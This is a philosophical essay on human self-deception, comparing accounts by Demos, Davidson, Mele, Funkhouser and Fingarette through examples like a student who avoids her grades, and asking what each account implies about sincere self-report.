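# Self-Deception as Disavowal or as False Belief, and What Each Means for Honest Self-Report

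## The puzzle: knowing the truth and sincerely denying it

People deceive themselves when a wish, a fear or some other motive leads them to affirm a falsehood against evidence they possess. In *Real self-deception*, Mele (1997) gives the stock examples of people who believe, despite strong evidence to the contrary, that their spouses are faithful, that their children do not use drugs or that they are not seriously ill. Moralists worried about self-deception well before analytic philosophers studied it. Joseph Butler and Adam Smith, both discussed in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*, thought that it lets people do wrong with an easy conscience. Philosophers still disagree about nearly every aspect of it, including its definition.

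One family of theories, which Alfred Mele has worked out most fully, holds that self-deceivers come to believe something false because a motive biased their thinking. Another, which goes back to Herbert Fingarette's book *Self-Deception* (1969), holds that they refuse to acknowledge as their own something they are doing or living through. Both have to explain why self-deceivers seem to know the truth and deny it, yet don't seem to be lying.

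### Ellen

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes Ellen, a student who says she is doing well in her biology class. She never looks at her quiz and test results, and says she does not need to because she knows she missed nothing. When her teacher tries to catch her after class to talk about her poor grades, she rushes off. She ignores the teacher's email with the subject line "your class performance". When she thinks of the results, the conversation or the email, she feels a flash of dread and a pit in her stomach, though outwardly she is calm and confident.

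Her conduct is the best reason for saying that she knows. She avoids just the things that would tell her how she is doing, and it is hard to see how she could avoid them so precisely without some idea of what they contain. A student who believed she was near the top of the class also wouldn't dread her own marks. Philosophers call this mismatch between what a self-deceiver says and what they do, feel or avoid *tension*. It is why people often say, once the truth is out, "You really knew all along." Van Fraassen (1985) holds in *The Peculiar Effects of Love and Desire* that the clearest cases of self-deception are those in which an observer can say this, or can at least say that the person would have had to admit the truth had they faced the issue honestly. He allows that in other cases the person did not know.

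People without philosophical training seem inclined to agree, at least about a similar character. Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel (2011), in *Knowing That P Without Believing That P*, gave passers-by on a Wisconsin campus a story about Tim, whose wife is having an affair. Tim has overheard her say "I love you, Mark" on the phone, and she has even confessed to him. He insists that she was joking, but he grows anxious whenever she comes home late. Of the thirty people asked whether Tim knows about the affair, 87% said yes. Of another thirty asked whether he believes it, 67% said yes, a difference too small to be statistically significant in groups of that size. Tim has far more explicit evidence than Ellen, so the results don't apply directly to her, but they make it hard to dismiss the claim that she knows as one only a philosopher would make.

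What Ellen says, and the way she says it, is evidence on the other side. She gains nothing by fooling her friends about biology. Suppose she also tells herself the same thing silently on the bus home: the tests went fine, the teacher fusses. Van Fraassen points out that people normally infer what someone believes from what they say when they have nothing to gain by saying it, and that this inference should be strongest when the speaker is talking only to themselves. By that test, Ellen thinks she is doing well. She also has not read a single result, which is a simpler reason to doubt that she knows the truth. Perhaps she remembers leaving half a paper blank, but the example includes no such memory, and a suspicion that she did badly might be enough to keep her away from the email.

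Van Fraassen is also wary of such examples. He complains that a case of a few lines tends to lead readers to the conclusion its author wants, whereas real life or a good novel would give them enough context to judge. Ellen's case is only a few lines long, so it can show where the difficulty lies but gives little support to a theory that merely fits it.

### Lies, errors and sincere denials

To *believe* something is to take it to be true, and people often believe falsehoods. They can *know* something only if it is true. Loxterkamp (1971) concludes in *Self-Deception* that nobody can know both that it is raining and that it is not, because both would have to be true, though it is logically possible to believe both. Most philosophers also hold that knowing something includes believing it, but Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel dispute this.

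Being *conscious* of a truth is different from merely knowing it. Loxterkamp imagines a man who says he will wear an orange shirt. When a friend objects that it will clash with his blue trousers, the man replies that he is aware of that, but the shirt is the only clean one. He already knew the colour of his trousers, though he wasn't thinking about it. The friend's remark made him conscious of it, which here means that he had it in mind and could state it immediately.

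To lie is to say something you believe is false, intending the hearer to accept it. It is still a lie if the hearer sees through it. Deception succeeds only if the hearer comes to believe something false, but it does not always require intention. Mele gives an example from his own life. He told his son that the boy's keys were on the desk, believing it himself, but they were not there. In one ordinary sense of the word he deceived his son, but he did not lie, because he believed what he said.

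A *sincere* report is a statement about oneself made without intending to mislead the hearer. A speaker can be sincere in this sense while being wrong, careless or evasive with themselves. Ellen's "I'm doing well" appears to be sincere. But it is not a simple error like Mele's about the keys, because Mele had no reason to stay away from the desk.

### Demos's model: lying to oneself

The modern discussion took its shape from "Lying to Oneself", a 1960 paper by the philosopher Raphael Demos. Demos took the word "self-deception" literally. His definition, which Bruce quotes in the 1975 doctoral thesis *An Investigation of Self-Deception*, is that B lies to C, or deceives C, when B intends to give C a mistaken belief, B succeeds, and B knows and believes that what he tells C is false. Demos knew that ordinary speech separates lying from deceiving, and he combined them on purpose. Self-deception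 is then the case in which B and C are the same person.

Let *p* stand for "Ellen is doing well in biology", and put Ellen in both places:

1. Ellen intends to give herself the mistaken belief that *p*.
2. She succeeds, so she believes that *p*.
3. She knows that what she tells herself is false, so she believes that not-*p*.

It follows that Ellen believes *p* and believes not-*p* at the same time, and that she brought this about on purpose. Each of these conclusions raises a separate paradox.

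The *static paradox* concerns her state of mind. How can one person believe a proposition and its negation at the same time? Much depends on how one describes the state, because three descriptions that sound alike are not equivalent:

- Ellen believes *p*, and Ellen does not believe *p*.
- Ellen believes *p*, and Ellen believes not-*p*.
- Ellen believes "*p* and not-*p*".

The opening description contradicts itself, so it cannot be true of anybody. Baghramian and Nicholson's alternative, in *The Puzzle of Self-Deception*, is that the self-deceiver has two beliefs with opposite contents, which they find jarring but not a straightforward logical contradiction. The steps from Demos's definition give Ellen such a pair of beliefs, so they do not make her logically impossible. Having the two beliefs is also different from having the single belief "*p* and not-*p*", which no one could knowingly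 accept. Donald Davidson, quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, called this the difference between believing contradictory propositions and believing a contradiction. A person has to put the two beliefs together to arrive at the single one, and people often fail to. Loxterkamp's example is a man who believes that Trudeau is married and that the prime minister of Canada is a bachelor, because he has not heard that Trudeau is the prime minister.

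That example shows that holding two opposed beliefs is logically possible, but it gives little help with Ellen, who isn't missing any such piece of information. Bruce calls pairs like "Jones is sitting" and "Jones is not sitting" flagrantly inconsistent. He argues that a person cannot believe either one without appreciating that it excludes the other, and that a person who appreciates this cannot believe both. In his view, Ellen could not simply know about the incompatibility as one more fact alongside her two beliefs, because for someone who grasps it, whatever makes *p* more credible also makes not-*p* less credible. If he is right, two opposed beliefs are possible in general but still very hard to ascribe to a self-deceiver.

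The *dynamic paradox* concerns the process of self-deception, specifically how a plan to deceive oneself can succeed when the planner knows about it. As Mele reconstructs the reasoning, people who do something intentionally do it knowingly, so if Ellen intentionally gets herself to believe that she is doing well, she knows what she is doing and knows that the belief is false. But nobody can fool a person who knows exactly what the trick is, even when that person is oneself. Loxterkamp, who finds it odd that Demos saw the trouble only in the two beliefs, thinks that the intention is suspect even apart from the problem of secrecy, because a belief is supposed to represent how things are, and deciding to believe something does not make it true.

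This paradox can be less severe when the deception takes time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an official who destroys the records of her illegal dealings and plants false ones, expecting to forget that she did so. A year later she reads the forgeries and believes she is innocent. She never needs to hold both beliefs at once, and by the time the deception works, she has forgotten it. Ellen, by contrast, avoids the email and says that all is well on the same day. Jean-Paul Sartre described this simultaneous kind of self-deception in a passage that *Can anosognosia vindicate traditionalism about self-deception?* quotes: "I must know the truth very exactly in order to conceal it more carefully".

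### Two levels of awareness

Demos saw the static difficulty but kept his analysis. He considered two solutions, that the beliefs alternate and that the unwelcome one becomes unconscious, and rejected both because they did not fit the evidence. As Loxterkamp reports it, that evidence included a mother who has convinced herself that her prodigal son is a fine boy but has a "nagging doubt" all the while. It also included a man who flatters himself about his success with women until his friends confront him with his failures, and then admits that he knew all along. In Demos's view, both beliefs are in consciousness at the same time.

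His own solution was to distinguish simple awareness from awareness with attention. A man absorbed in a film stops noticing his headache until the film ends, though he still has it. Similarly, Ellen would be aware of both propositions but attend only to the pleasant one, so she would never compare them.

Demos's analysis is surely partly right, as even Bruce, who rejects it, says. Distraction is a large part of how people deceive themselves. But Loxterkamp argues that the solution uses "aware" in two senses. In the trousers example, being aware of a fact means knowing it without thinking about it. Attending to a proposition doesn't even require believing it, since one can dwell on the proposition that King Arthur led the Knights of the Round Table and neither accept nor reject it. If Demos insists that the attentive level is simple awareness with noticing added, then Ellen's belief that she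 is doing well also exists on the simple level, alongside its opposite, and the two beliefs clash in the way he wanted to prevent.

Bruce objects that self-deceivers don't behave like people who have merely failed to compare two beliefs. Such people would sometimes assert one belief and sometimes the other. Self-deceivers assert one and reject the other, and they treat any argument for the unwelcome proposition as an attack on the welcome one, so they have evidently compared the two. He concludes that the self-deceiver knows the truth and has no false belief on the matter, a position he says no earlier writer in the debate had taken.

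Inattention also ends too easily to explain Ellen's denial. The man in blue trousers agreed as soon as a friend remarked on them. Ellen's friends can ask her directly how biology is going, which brings the subject to her attention, but she still says it is going well. Demos says that a person may ignore something deliberately, which would explain why a question is not enough. But then Ellen has to keep her mind off the truth on purpose, and it seems she must be conscious of the truth to do that. Bruce counts this as a paradox in its own right.

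### Three claims that cannot all be true

Both of the classic paradoxes depend on modelling self-deception on a lie told to someone else, and Mele refuses the model. If "deceived" can mean no more than "mistaken", as in the case of the keys, then a person can deceive themselves without intending to and without ever having believed the truth. This is a fair point about the word. It leaves Ellen hurrying away from her teacher, though, and a puzzle about her remains that does not use the word "deceive" or ascribe to her either a second belief or a plan. It consists of three claims, each of which sounds reasonable:

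1. The self-deceiver knows the truth.
2. Anyone who knows a truth is conscious of it when someone asks about it.
3. The self-deceiver is not conscious of the truth when someone asks about it, and so is not lying.

These three claims cannot all be true. If Ellen knows that she is doing badly, and knowledge comes to mind when someone asks for it, then she is aware of the truth as she denies it, and her denial looks like an ordinary lie. If knowledge comes to mind when someone asks for it, but the truth does not come to Ellen's mind, then she does not know it. And if she knows the truth but is not conscious of it, then a person can know something and not have it in mind even when asked about it directly.

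The claim about questions needs an exception for lapses of memory. In another of Myers-Schulz and Schwitzgebel's stories, Kate has studied the date of Queen Elizabeth's death, but she panics in the last minute of an exam and writes "1603", thinking it is a guess. Of the thirty people they asked, 87% said that she knew the date. Unlike Ellen, though, Kate was struggling to remember the answer.

Some philosophers reject the claim that the self-deceiver is unconscious of the truth and not lying. Baghramian and Nicholson report Mary Haight's view that self-deception in the strict sense is incoherent, so supposed self-deceivers are really deceiving other people. Demos rejects the claim in part, since he holds that self-deceivers are conscious of the unwelcome truth but don't attend to it, and that they lie to themselves.

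Theories descended from Fingarette's reject the claim that knowledge comes to mind when someone asks for it. He treats becoming explicitly conscious of something as an act that a person can withhold. Bruce takes the same approach, although he thinks Fingarette did not ultimately credit the self-deceiver with knowledge in the literal sense. Davidson rejects the claim for a different reason, because he supposes that a boundary in the mind keeps the two beliefs apart. Philosophers who think Ellen believes she is failing, and is wrong only about what she believes, also reject it.

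Mele and others reject the remaining claim, that Ellen knows she is not doing well. They hold what philosophers call a *deflationary account*, on which self-deception is a false belief produced by motivated bias, with no hidden true belief and no intention to deceive. On this account, Ellen believes she is doing well. She may also suspect that she is not, and they think a suspicion is enough to explain the dread and the unopened email.

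## Theories on which the self-deceiver holds a false belief

Davidson, Mele and the philosopher Eric Funkhouser all hold that Ellen has a false belief, but they disagree about which belief it is and what else she believes. Davidson holds that she believes both that she is doing well and that she isn't. On Mele's view, she need only believe that she is doing well. Funkhouser holds that she believes she is doing badly but mistakenly thinks she believes she is doing well.

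### A boundary in the mind

Davidson begins with how people explain each other's beliefs. Usually the cause of a belief is also a reason for it. Someone who sees wet umbrellas comes to believe that it is raining, and wet umbrellas are evidence of rain. But if Ellen believes that she is doing well because she wants to be, her wish causes the belief without giving her any reason to think it true. Davidson argues in *Problems of Rationality* (2004) that any account of irrationality has to allow for mental causes of this kind, and that a person can have them only if the mind has semi-independent parts.

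Davidson tells a story about himself that helps to separate irrationality from error. He came home one warm afternoon, when the doors stood open, and walked into the house next door, a mirror image of his own. He wasn't surprised to find his neighbour's wife there, because she often visited. When she offered him a drink, he thought it kind of her, and when he noticed unfamiliar furniture, he supposed that his wife had been making changes. He was explaining away the evidence, but it had not occurred to him that he might be in the wrong house. Suppose instead that he had asked himself whose house it was, admitted that the evidence favoured the neighbour's, and still believed it was his own. He would then have broken a principle he accepted, that people should believe what their total evidence supports. Davidson concludes that irrationality is a conflict between a person's attitudes and principles,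 so no belief is irrational taken alone, however odd it looks.

On this view, Ellen starts with the true belief that she is doing badly, and the distress it causes gives her a motive to believe something else. *Self-Deception and Shifts of Attention* (Lynch 2014) quotes Davidson's remark that what the self-deceiver does may be no more than "an intentional directing of attention away from the evidence". Ellen ends up believing that she is doing well, but she still has the original belief, and a mental boundary keeps her from putting the two together.

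Davidson places this boundary wherever one attitude causes another without being a reason for it. Each side contains enough beliefs and desires to produce behaviour in the usual way, but he denies that either side must contain "a little agent". Others divide the mind more deeply. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Pears made the deceiving part a separate centre of agency, and Amélie Rorty described fairly autonomous subagents with their own beliefs, desires and intentions.

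Critics suspect that these philosophers invented the divisions to get rid of the paradoxes. In his encyclopedia entry *Self-Deception*, Van Leeuwen (2013) quotes Mark Johnston's complaint that Davidson's self-deceiver looks like the victim of "something like multiple-personality". Van Leeuwen adds that a deceiving subsystem would need to have deception as its goal, believe the truth, pass information to the main system and know what the main system already knew. That is a lot to assume to explain an everyday case like a student not opening an email. This is a fair objection to Pears, but it applies less to Davidson, who doesn't think that one part of the mind has to act as a deceiver.

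Davidson can also say that his boundaries occur outside self-deception. He points out that a person may remember a name by humming a tune, though the tune is no reason for thinking the name correct. Someone who sets out to get rid of a bad desire is also moved by considerations outside that desire. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, even philosophers who think self-deception is intentional tend to agree that a theory should use only divisions already needed to explain ordinary behaviour. Davidson's arguably pass this test, but the more ordinary they are, the less they explain irrationality. Nobody is irrational for humming a tune, and Davidson concedes that his scheme isn't sufficient for irrationality. The explanation also risks being circular. If the only sign of a boundary is that Ellen's two beliefs fail to affect each other as they should, citing the boundary does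 little to explain that failure.

Weakness of will, or acting against one's own better judgement, raises doubt about whether any boundary is necessary. *Davidson on Irrationality and Division* discusses John Heil's example of Wayne, who insults a student although he judges that he shouldn't. Heil thinks we can explain this without a partitioned mind, while the paper sides with Davidson. Davidson says that weak-willed people typically know what they are doing and admit that it is irrational, so the boundary in their case, unlike Ellen's, need not hide anything.

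Lynch notes that Davidson admitted his talk of partitions was metaphorical, and he sees only two ways a boundary could literally hide a belief: either Ellen isn't thinking about her poor results or she has forgotten them. If she merely isn't thinking about them, the view fails as Demos's did, since a friend's question would bring them to mind. If she has forgotten them, it is hard to see how they could make her avoid her teacher. Lynch also argues that, on balance, experiments on thought suppression count against the idea that people can make themselves forget something by turning their attention elsewhere.

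Davidson has a possible answer, because he allows for unconscious beliefs that differ from conscious ones only in that the person is unaware of them. Such a belief could guide where Ellen walks without coming to mind. He says we may stipulate such states when the person denies having them and they explain behaviour we couldn't otherwise explain. Some psychologists have reported that people can flexibly pursue goals they aren't conscious of, which would support his answer, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes that research as controversial. We then need to attribute an unconscious belief to Ellen only if nothing simpler would explain her conduct.

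### Mele's conditions

Mele thinks that something simpler does, namely a motivated false belief. Mele (2012), in *When Are We Self-Deceived?*, gives six conditions for entering self-deception by acquiring a belief that *p*:

1. The belief that *p* is false.
2. The person treats evidence that bears, or seems to bear, on *p* in a way that is biased by a motive.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in a normal way rather than through some freak chain of events.
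4. The evidence the person has at the time supports not-*p* more strongly than it supports *p*.
5. The person consciously believes that there is a significant chance that not-*p*.
6. The person acquires the belief through "reflective, critical reasoning" and is wrong to regard that reasoning as properly directed.

Mele claims that these six conditions are jointly sufficient for self-deception, but not that every self-deceiver meets them all. His example of Betty shows why he doesn't insist on the fourth. Betty works for a political candidate and has heard that he is sexist. Hoping that he isn't, she combs through his voting record and consults people in her own campaign office. She misses some obvious evidence against him, so the evidence she has may favour him. Mele still counts her as self-deceived, because her own biased search left her with that evidence. Ellen is in a similar position,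 since she has refused to look at her results and what she has seen so far may not prove much.

The first four conditions come from Mele's earlier work. He added the fifth in response to critics, such as Robert Audi, who thought that someone could meet those four without feeling any tension. Mele himself doesn't think tension is necessary. He imagines Rex, who reads the referees' comments on his rejected paper and decides that they misunderstood him. A few days later, in a more impartial mood, he sees that they were right. Mele thinks Rex deceived himself even if he never had a moment's doubt. But with the fifth condition, the list no longer settles whether Rex deceived himself if he felt no tension, so people who require tension have less reason to object to it.

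The sixth condition rules out cases like one that Mele takes from Dion Scott-Kakures, in which a hungry cat mistakes a noise for the sound of food going into her bowl and runs into the room. Hunger may have biased what she heard, but it would be strange to call her self-deceived. Human self-deceivers think the matter over and believe they are following the evidence when a wish is directing their inquiry.

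According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Richard Holton has a related reason for thinking that self-deception requires some error about oneself. A person might cheerfully admit to ignoring certain facts because they would spoil a cherished belief. Holton would call this person wilfully ignorant rather than self-deceived, because they are not mistaken about how they came by the belief. Jordi Fernández, however, worries that Mele's sixth condition leaves out people who never reflect on their reasons. This would be a serious problem for a definition, but it matters less for a list of sufficient conditions.

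### How a motive biases inquiry

Mele's account depends mostly on the second condition, and he describes several ways of meeting it. Rex discounts evidence that he would have taken seriously if he hadn't hoped the paper was good. Sid, who is in love with his classmate Roz, treats unwelcome evidence as support. When she turns down his invitations and reminds him that she has a boyfriend, he decides that she is playing hard to get. Betty's bias affects what she looks for. Beth, a twelve-year-old whose father has recently died, attends to evidence selectively. She likes looking at photographs of herself with him and avoids the ones in which he is enjoying himself with her brothers. She comes to believe, falsely, that she was his favourite.

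None of these people starts out believing the truth and then tries to change their mind. To explain how a wish alone could have such effects, Mele turns to unintentional biases that need no motive, which psychologists sometimes call "cold". People notice and remember vivid information more readily than dull information. They judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, so they overestimate how many English words begin with *r* compared with those that have *r* as the third letter. When they test a hypothesis, they tend to look for cases that would confirm it.

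A wish can trigger these habits. If Sid hopes that Roz loves him, it occurs to him that she does, and he tests that hypothesis instead of its opposite. His ordinary tendency to look for confirming evidence then leads him to believe it. He may do plenty of things on purpose, such as going over their conversations, without intending to deceive himself. Because he has no such intention, his strategy doesn't defeat itself, which is how Mele avoids the dynamic paradox.

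Experimental evidence indicates that motives affect how people treat information. In a study by Ziva Kunda that Mele describes, 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a disease associated, in its advanced stages, with breast cancer. They then rated on a six-point scale how convinced they were. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were significantly less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, who were not at risk according to the article, those who consumed a lot were slightly more convinced than those who consumed little. When the article described only modest dangers, the women who consumed a lot of caffeine were no more sceptical than the others.

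In *Self-deception as omission*, Gibson (2020) describes an experiment by Peter Ditto and David Lopez in which people tested their saliva for an enzyme deficiency that the experimenters had made up. The test strip never changed colour. People who thought this meant they were healthy accepted the result fairly quickly. Those who thought it meant they had the deficiency left the strip in the cup longer, dipped it again, put it directly in their mouths, shook it and blew on it.

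These experiments support Mele's second condition. They show that people demand more evidence for unwelcome conclusions, and they give no sign of a second, hidden belief. But they don't show that anyone deceived themselves. The women who doubted the article may have had good reasons, and Gibson points out that the people who accepted the good news about their enzymes were right to, since they were healthy and had no further evidence to find.

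Robert Lockie has raised a harder problem, which Gibson takes up. Photographs of Beth's father with her brothers are painful to look at whatever they prove, but an email about grades is unpleasant only because of what Ellen might learn from it. If she avoids it for that reason, it seems that she must already understand what it would show, and so she is again keeping herself from a truth she has grasped.

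In reply to a similar argument by Davidson, Mele says that people can find evidence threatening without believing that it outweighs the evidence on the other side. That seems right about Ellen. She can feel threatened just by thinking that the email might contain bad news, even if she doesn't know how she did. The reply is less convincing for a person who has already read all the evidence and keeps avoiding the worst of it. Gibson himself proposes that people often acquire a comforting belief through some ordinary bias and then deliberately fail to check it. On his account, they don't need to find any evidence threatening, because the comfort of the belief is enough to keep them from looking further. But Ellen feels dread when she sees the email, so she isn't moved by comfort alone.

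### The cost of being wrong

José Luis Bermúdez challenges Mele to explain why, if a desire can bias belief without any intention, people don't believe everything they would like to be true. Mele considers Don, an academic much like Rex. While finishing his paper, Don badly wanted it to be ready, and he had about as much evidence that it was ready as he later had that the journal had wrongly rejected it. Yet he did not persuade himself that it was ready, and he worked on it for another week. After the rejection, he did persuade himself that the referees were wrong. One explanation is that Don secretly decided to deceive himself on the second occasion only. Mele replies that something would have to explain why Don decided to do so then, and that whatever explains the decision might explain the bias directly, without a decision.

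Mele suggests that Don's two possible mistakes differed in how bad they would be for him. Don strongly wanted to avoid submitting a paper that wasn't ready, but wrongly blaming the referees would do him little harm. Mele draws on a theory of how ordinary people test hypotheses, taken from work by James Friedrich and by Yaacov Trope and Akiva Liberman. According to this theory, people try above all to avoid errors with serious consequences. They believe a hypothesis and stop testing it once their confidence in it reaches an acceptance threshold, and they disbelieve it once their confidence that it is false reaches a rejection threshold. Each threshold depends mainly on how bad the corresponding mistake would be, compared with the effort of gathering more information.

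A simplified model, which is not Mele's own, makes the idea easier to see. It leaves out the effort of gathering information and replaces the two thresholds with one. Let *q* be the probability of *p* on the evidence, C1 the cost of wrongly believing *p*, and C2 the cost of wrongly rejecting it. A person who believes *p* will be wrong with probability 1 − *q*, so the expected cost of believing is (1 − *q*) × C1. The expected cost of rejecting *p* is *q* × C2. Believing is cheaper when

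(1 − *q*) × C1 < *q* × C2,

which is the same as

*q* > C1 / (C1 + C2).

Let *p* again be "Ellen is doing well in biology". Suppose wrongly believing it would do her 2 units of harm, because she would put off getting help, and wrongly rejecting it would do her 8, because she would be miserable for no reason. Her threshold is 2 / (2 + 8), or 0.2. Her academic adviser has no stake in the answer and would regret either mistake equally, so the adviser's threshold is 0.5. Suppose the evidence gives *p* a probability of 0.35. For Ellen, believing *p* has an expected harm of 0.65 × 2 = 1.3, and rejecting it has an expected harm of 0.35 × 8 = 2.8. She therefore believes that she is doing well, although her adviser, who has the same evidence, does not.

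The model also shows how the same wish can lead to self-deception in one case and not in another. If Ellen would lose her scholarship by failing biology, wrongly believing that she is doing well becomes much more harmful. If C1 therefore rises from 2 to 12, her threshold rises to 12 / 20, or 0.6. At 0.35 she no longer believes that she is doing well, although she wants it to be true as much as ever.

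This account can even explain how people deceive themselves into believing something they don't want to be true. Mele's example is a jealous husband who believes on thin evidence that his wife is having an affair. Suppose missing a real affair would be nine times as bad for him as a false suspicion, because he would do nothing to save the marriage. Then it must be more than 90% likely that she is faithful before he will believe it, and evidence that makes it 80% likely won't reassure him.

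The model has a problem, however, if 0.35 is Ellen's own confidence that she is doing well. Mele says that readers who prefer to think in degrees may take "believes that *p*" to mean believing it to a degree greater than 0.5, and by that standard Ellen doesn't believe that she is doing well. It is better to treat 0.35 as the confidence an impartial reader would have given the evidence. Ellen's stronger aversion to one error must then change how she treats that evidence as well as how much of it she demands, so that her own confidence rises above 0.5. Mele thinks it can do both. He holds that a strong aversion to one error can lead people to look for evidence on one side only, give that evidence more attention and read neutral facts as supporting that side. The formula captures only the difference in how much evidence people require.

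The model may also make Ellen look too sensible. She has chosen the belief with the lower expected cost, as a prudent person might choose an insurance policy. Davidson calls this the underlying paradox of irrationality: if we explain irrational behaviour too well, we turn it into "a concealed form of rationality". But the unhappiness Ellen would feel if she thought she was failing is not evidence that she isn't. She is still irrational by the principle that people should believe what their total evidence supports.

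Bermúdez objects that people sometimes have the desires and costs that Mele's account uses to explain self-deception, and still don't deceive themselves. Mele and Funkhouser answer that nobody has a complete theory of how beliefs form, so demanding one for self-deceptive beliefs alone is unreasonable. That is fair as long as Mele's account is meant to explain how self-deception happens, not to predict when it will.

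### Dr Androvna's will

The most persistent objection to Mele concerns the tension between what self-deceivers say and how they act. In an example of Rorty's, retold in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the cancer specialist Dr Androvna denies that she has cancer but draws up a detailed will and writes letters, far more effusive than usual for her, that hint at her coming departure. If she has only the false belief that she is well, it is hard to explain why she acts as if she knows she is dying.

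Mele replies that Androvna may believe she doesn't have cancer and also believe that there is a significant chance that she does. This is his fifth condition, and the two beliefs don't contradict each other. A traveller can believe that her plane will land safely and still buy life insurance at the airport. Dying without a will could be a disaster for Androvna's family, while writing an unnecessary one would take only an afternoon, so a fairly small chance of death is reason enough to write it. On this account, the fact that Androvna wrote a will is very weak evidence that she thinks she is dying.

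Her letters are harder to explain. People don't usually say farewell because of a modest risk, and a cancer specialist is better placed than most to know what her symptoms mean. Audi, Funkhouser, Fernández and others argue that in some cases the conflict between what people say and what they do is so deep that we have to ascribe the unwelcome belief to them. Some of these critics conclude that Mele has described only one kind of self-deception. Others think he hasn't described self-deception at all, because a person who sincerely and wholeheartedly believes a falsehood is simply deluded.

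Mele's defenders reply to this last argument that if Androvna knows she has cancer and merely says she doesn't, she doesn't seem to be deceived about anything. She resembles people who avoid thinking about a painful fact, which John Longeway calls escapism. Mele also asks why we should deny that she believes she is well, at least to some degree, if she sincerely says so. Chan and Rowbottom offer a compromise, on which a self-deceiver's confidence rises and falls. In their example, a husband finds threatening evidence about his wife and loses nearly all his confidence in her. His despair then leads him to look for signs of her love, and his confidence rises higher than the evidence warrants. Androvna's confidence that she is well could likewise fall on bad nights, when she writes her letters, and recover by morning, when she denies her illness.

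Funkhouser thinks that the two sides are partly arguing about which cases are typical. That may be so, but it doesn't settle whether Androvna believes she has cancer or only suspects it. Her will is poor evidence of belief because even a small risk of cancer would justify making one. Better evidence would come from choices that a small risk wouldn't affect. Suppose a friend invites her on a cheap holiday the following spring. If she merely suspects that she has cancer, she should be willing to book it. If she keeps finding reasons not to, and also stops ordering journals and gives away her winter coats, suspicion becomes a less and less plausible explanation. Rorty's example includes no such details, so it doesn't refute Mele. But people who behave this way surely exist, and a theory on which they hold the unwelcome belief has an advantage in explaining them.

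### Believing that one believes

Funkhouser and Fernández hold, without dividing the mind, that Androvna believes she has cancer. This belief explains the will and the letters. She also believes, falsely, that she believes she is well. This *second-order* belief (a belief about one's own beliefs) explains why she says she is well and why she isn't lying when she says it.

The static paradox disappears because the two beliefs, one about her body and the other about her mind, are not opposites. "I have cancer" and "I believe that I don't have cancer" could even both be true, as they are for people whose disease nobody has detected. Funkhouser and Fernández therefore don't need a boundary to keep the beliefs apart, but they do have to suppose that people can be badly wrong about what they believe. Ellen might make this mistake by noticing how calm she sounds when she talks about biology and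 concluding that she must think it is going well.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality, reached a similar idea by another route in his 2007 blog post "Belief in Belief". In an example he borrowed from the astronomer Carl Sagan, a man claims to have a dragon in his garage. When a visitor asks to see it, the man says it is invisible. When the visitor offers to listen for its breathing, he says it is silent. When the visitor proposes throwing flour in the air to reveal its shape, he says flour passes through it. Yudkowsky argues that the man knows in advance which results he will have to explain away, so he must expect the same results as someone who thinks there is no dragon. Yet he may sincerely think that he believes in it.

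The same reasoning applies to Ellen, who avoids exactly the things that could prove her wrong. It isn't conclusive, because a person who only suspected the truth could also work out which tests to avoid. The phrase "belief in belief", which Yudkowsky took from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, covers both thinking that it is good to believe something and thinking that you do believe it. Many people who wish they were religious think that it is good to believe but know that they don't. Only the second sense, thinking that you believe something, fits the mistake that Funkhouser and Fernández describe.

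Van Leeuwen objects with the example of a woman who has plenty of signs that her business is failing but insists that things are picking up. She takes out a loan, expecting profits to repay it. If she believes the business will fail, the loan makes no sense. Adding that she believes she believes it will succeed doesn't help, because that is a belief about her own mind, not an expectation of profit. Funkhouser could say that she borrows because she sees herself as someone who has faith in the business and does what such a person would do. People do act to live up to a picture of themselves, but that is a strained explanation of why someone would risk a large sum of money.

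Mele has the simpler account of the businesswoman. She believes that the business will recover, so she borrows, but she doubts it enough to avoid her accountant. Nothing Ellen does, apart from talking, suggests that she thinks she is doing well. If she had signed up for an advanced biology course, her case would be more like the businesswoman's. One theory may not cover both women. There is good reason to think that people believe what they say when they stake something on it. It is more plausible that they are wrong about what they believe if they only say it and everything else they do suggests otherwise.

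Mele and Lynch object that theories of this kind take the deception out of self-deception, because the person never comes to believe the welcome falsehood. This is a good objection to a theory on which Ellen only says that she is doing well, but it is weaker against Funkhouser and Fernández, who think she is deceived about her own mind.

### What the denial gets wrong

On all three accounts, Ellen is sincere when she tells a friend that she is doing well in biology, but what she says is false. The accounts differ over what she is mistaken about, which is easier to see if she says both "I'm doing well in biology" and "I believe I'm doing well in biology".

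If Mele is right, she is wrong about her grades but reports her belief about them correctly. She may still be wrong about how she formed that belief, since she thinks she weighed the evidence fairly. Her friend can learn from her what she believes, but not why she believes it.

If Funkhouser and Fernández are right, Ellen believes the truth about her grades but is mistaken about what she believes. "I believe I'm doing well" is then false, however sincerely she says it. A friend who wanted to know what Ellen really thought would do better to watch what she does when the email arrives than to ask her.

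On Davidson's account, Ellen believes both that she is doing well and that she is doing badly. When she reports the first belief, her report is true, even though she is not in fact doing well. If her friend asked about the second, she would falsely deny having it. Her friend could not tell from the way she spoke which answer was true.

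## Becoming conscious as something a person does

Davidson, Mele and Funkhouser begin by asking what Ellen believes. Fingarette thought this question had misled philosophers. He calls holding two incompatible beliefs an "at most mildly odd condition" and locates the deep paradox in the self-deceiver's "knowing, intentional ignorance", in passages from his 1969 book that Bruce quotes. Demos's account had already run into this difficulty, because Ellen would seem to need the truth in mind to keep it out.

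### Consciousness pictured as sight

Fingarette blames the difficulty on a habit of picturing consciousness as a kind of seeing. People say that a truth stared someone in the face, or that someone was blind to it. A person with good eyesight who faces a well-lit object doesn't decide whether to see it. If consciousness works the same way, Ellen will be conscious of whatever is in her mind unless she looks away or something blocks her view. But to look away deliberately, she has to know where not to look. And if something blocks her view, a theorist has to explain what put it there, which is one reason philosophers have divided the mind into parts.

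Sigmund Freud, the founder of psychoanalysis, took the picture almost literally. Bruce reports that in *The Interpretation of Dreams*, Freud likened consciousness to a sense organ for detecting the qualities of mental states.

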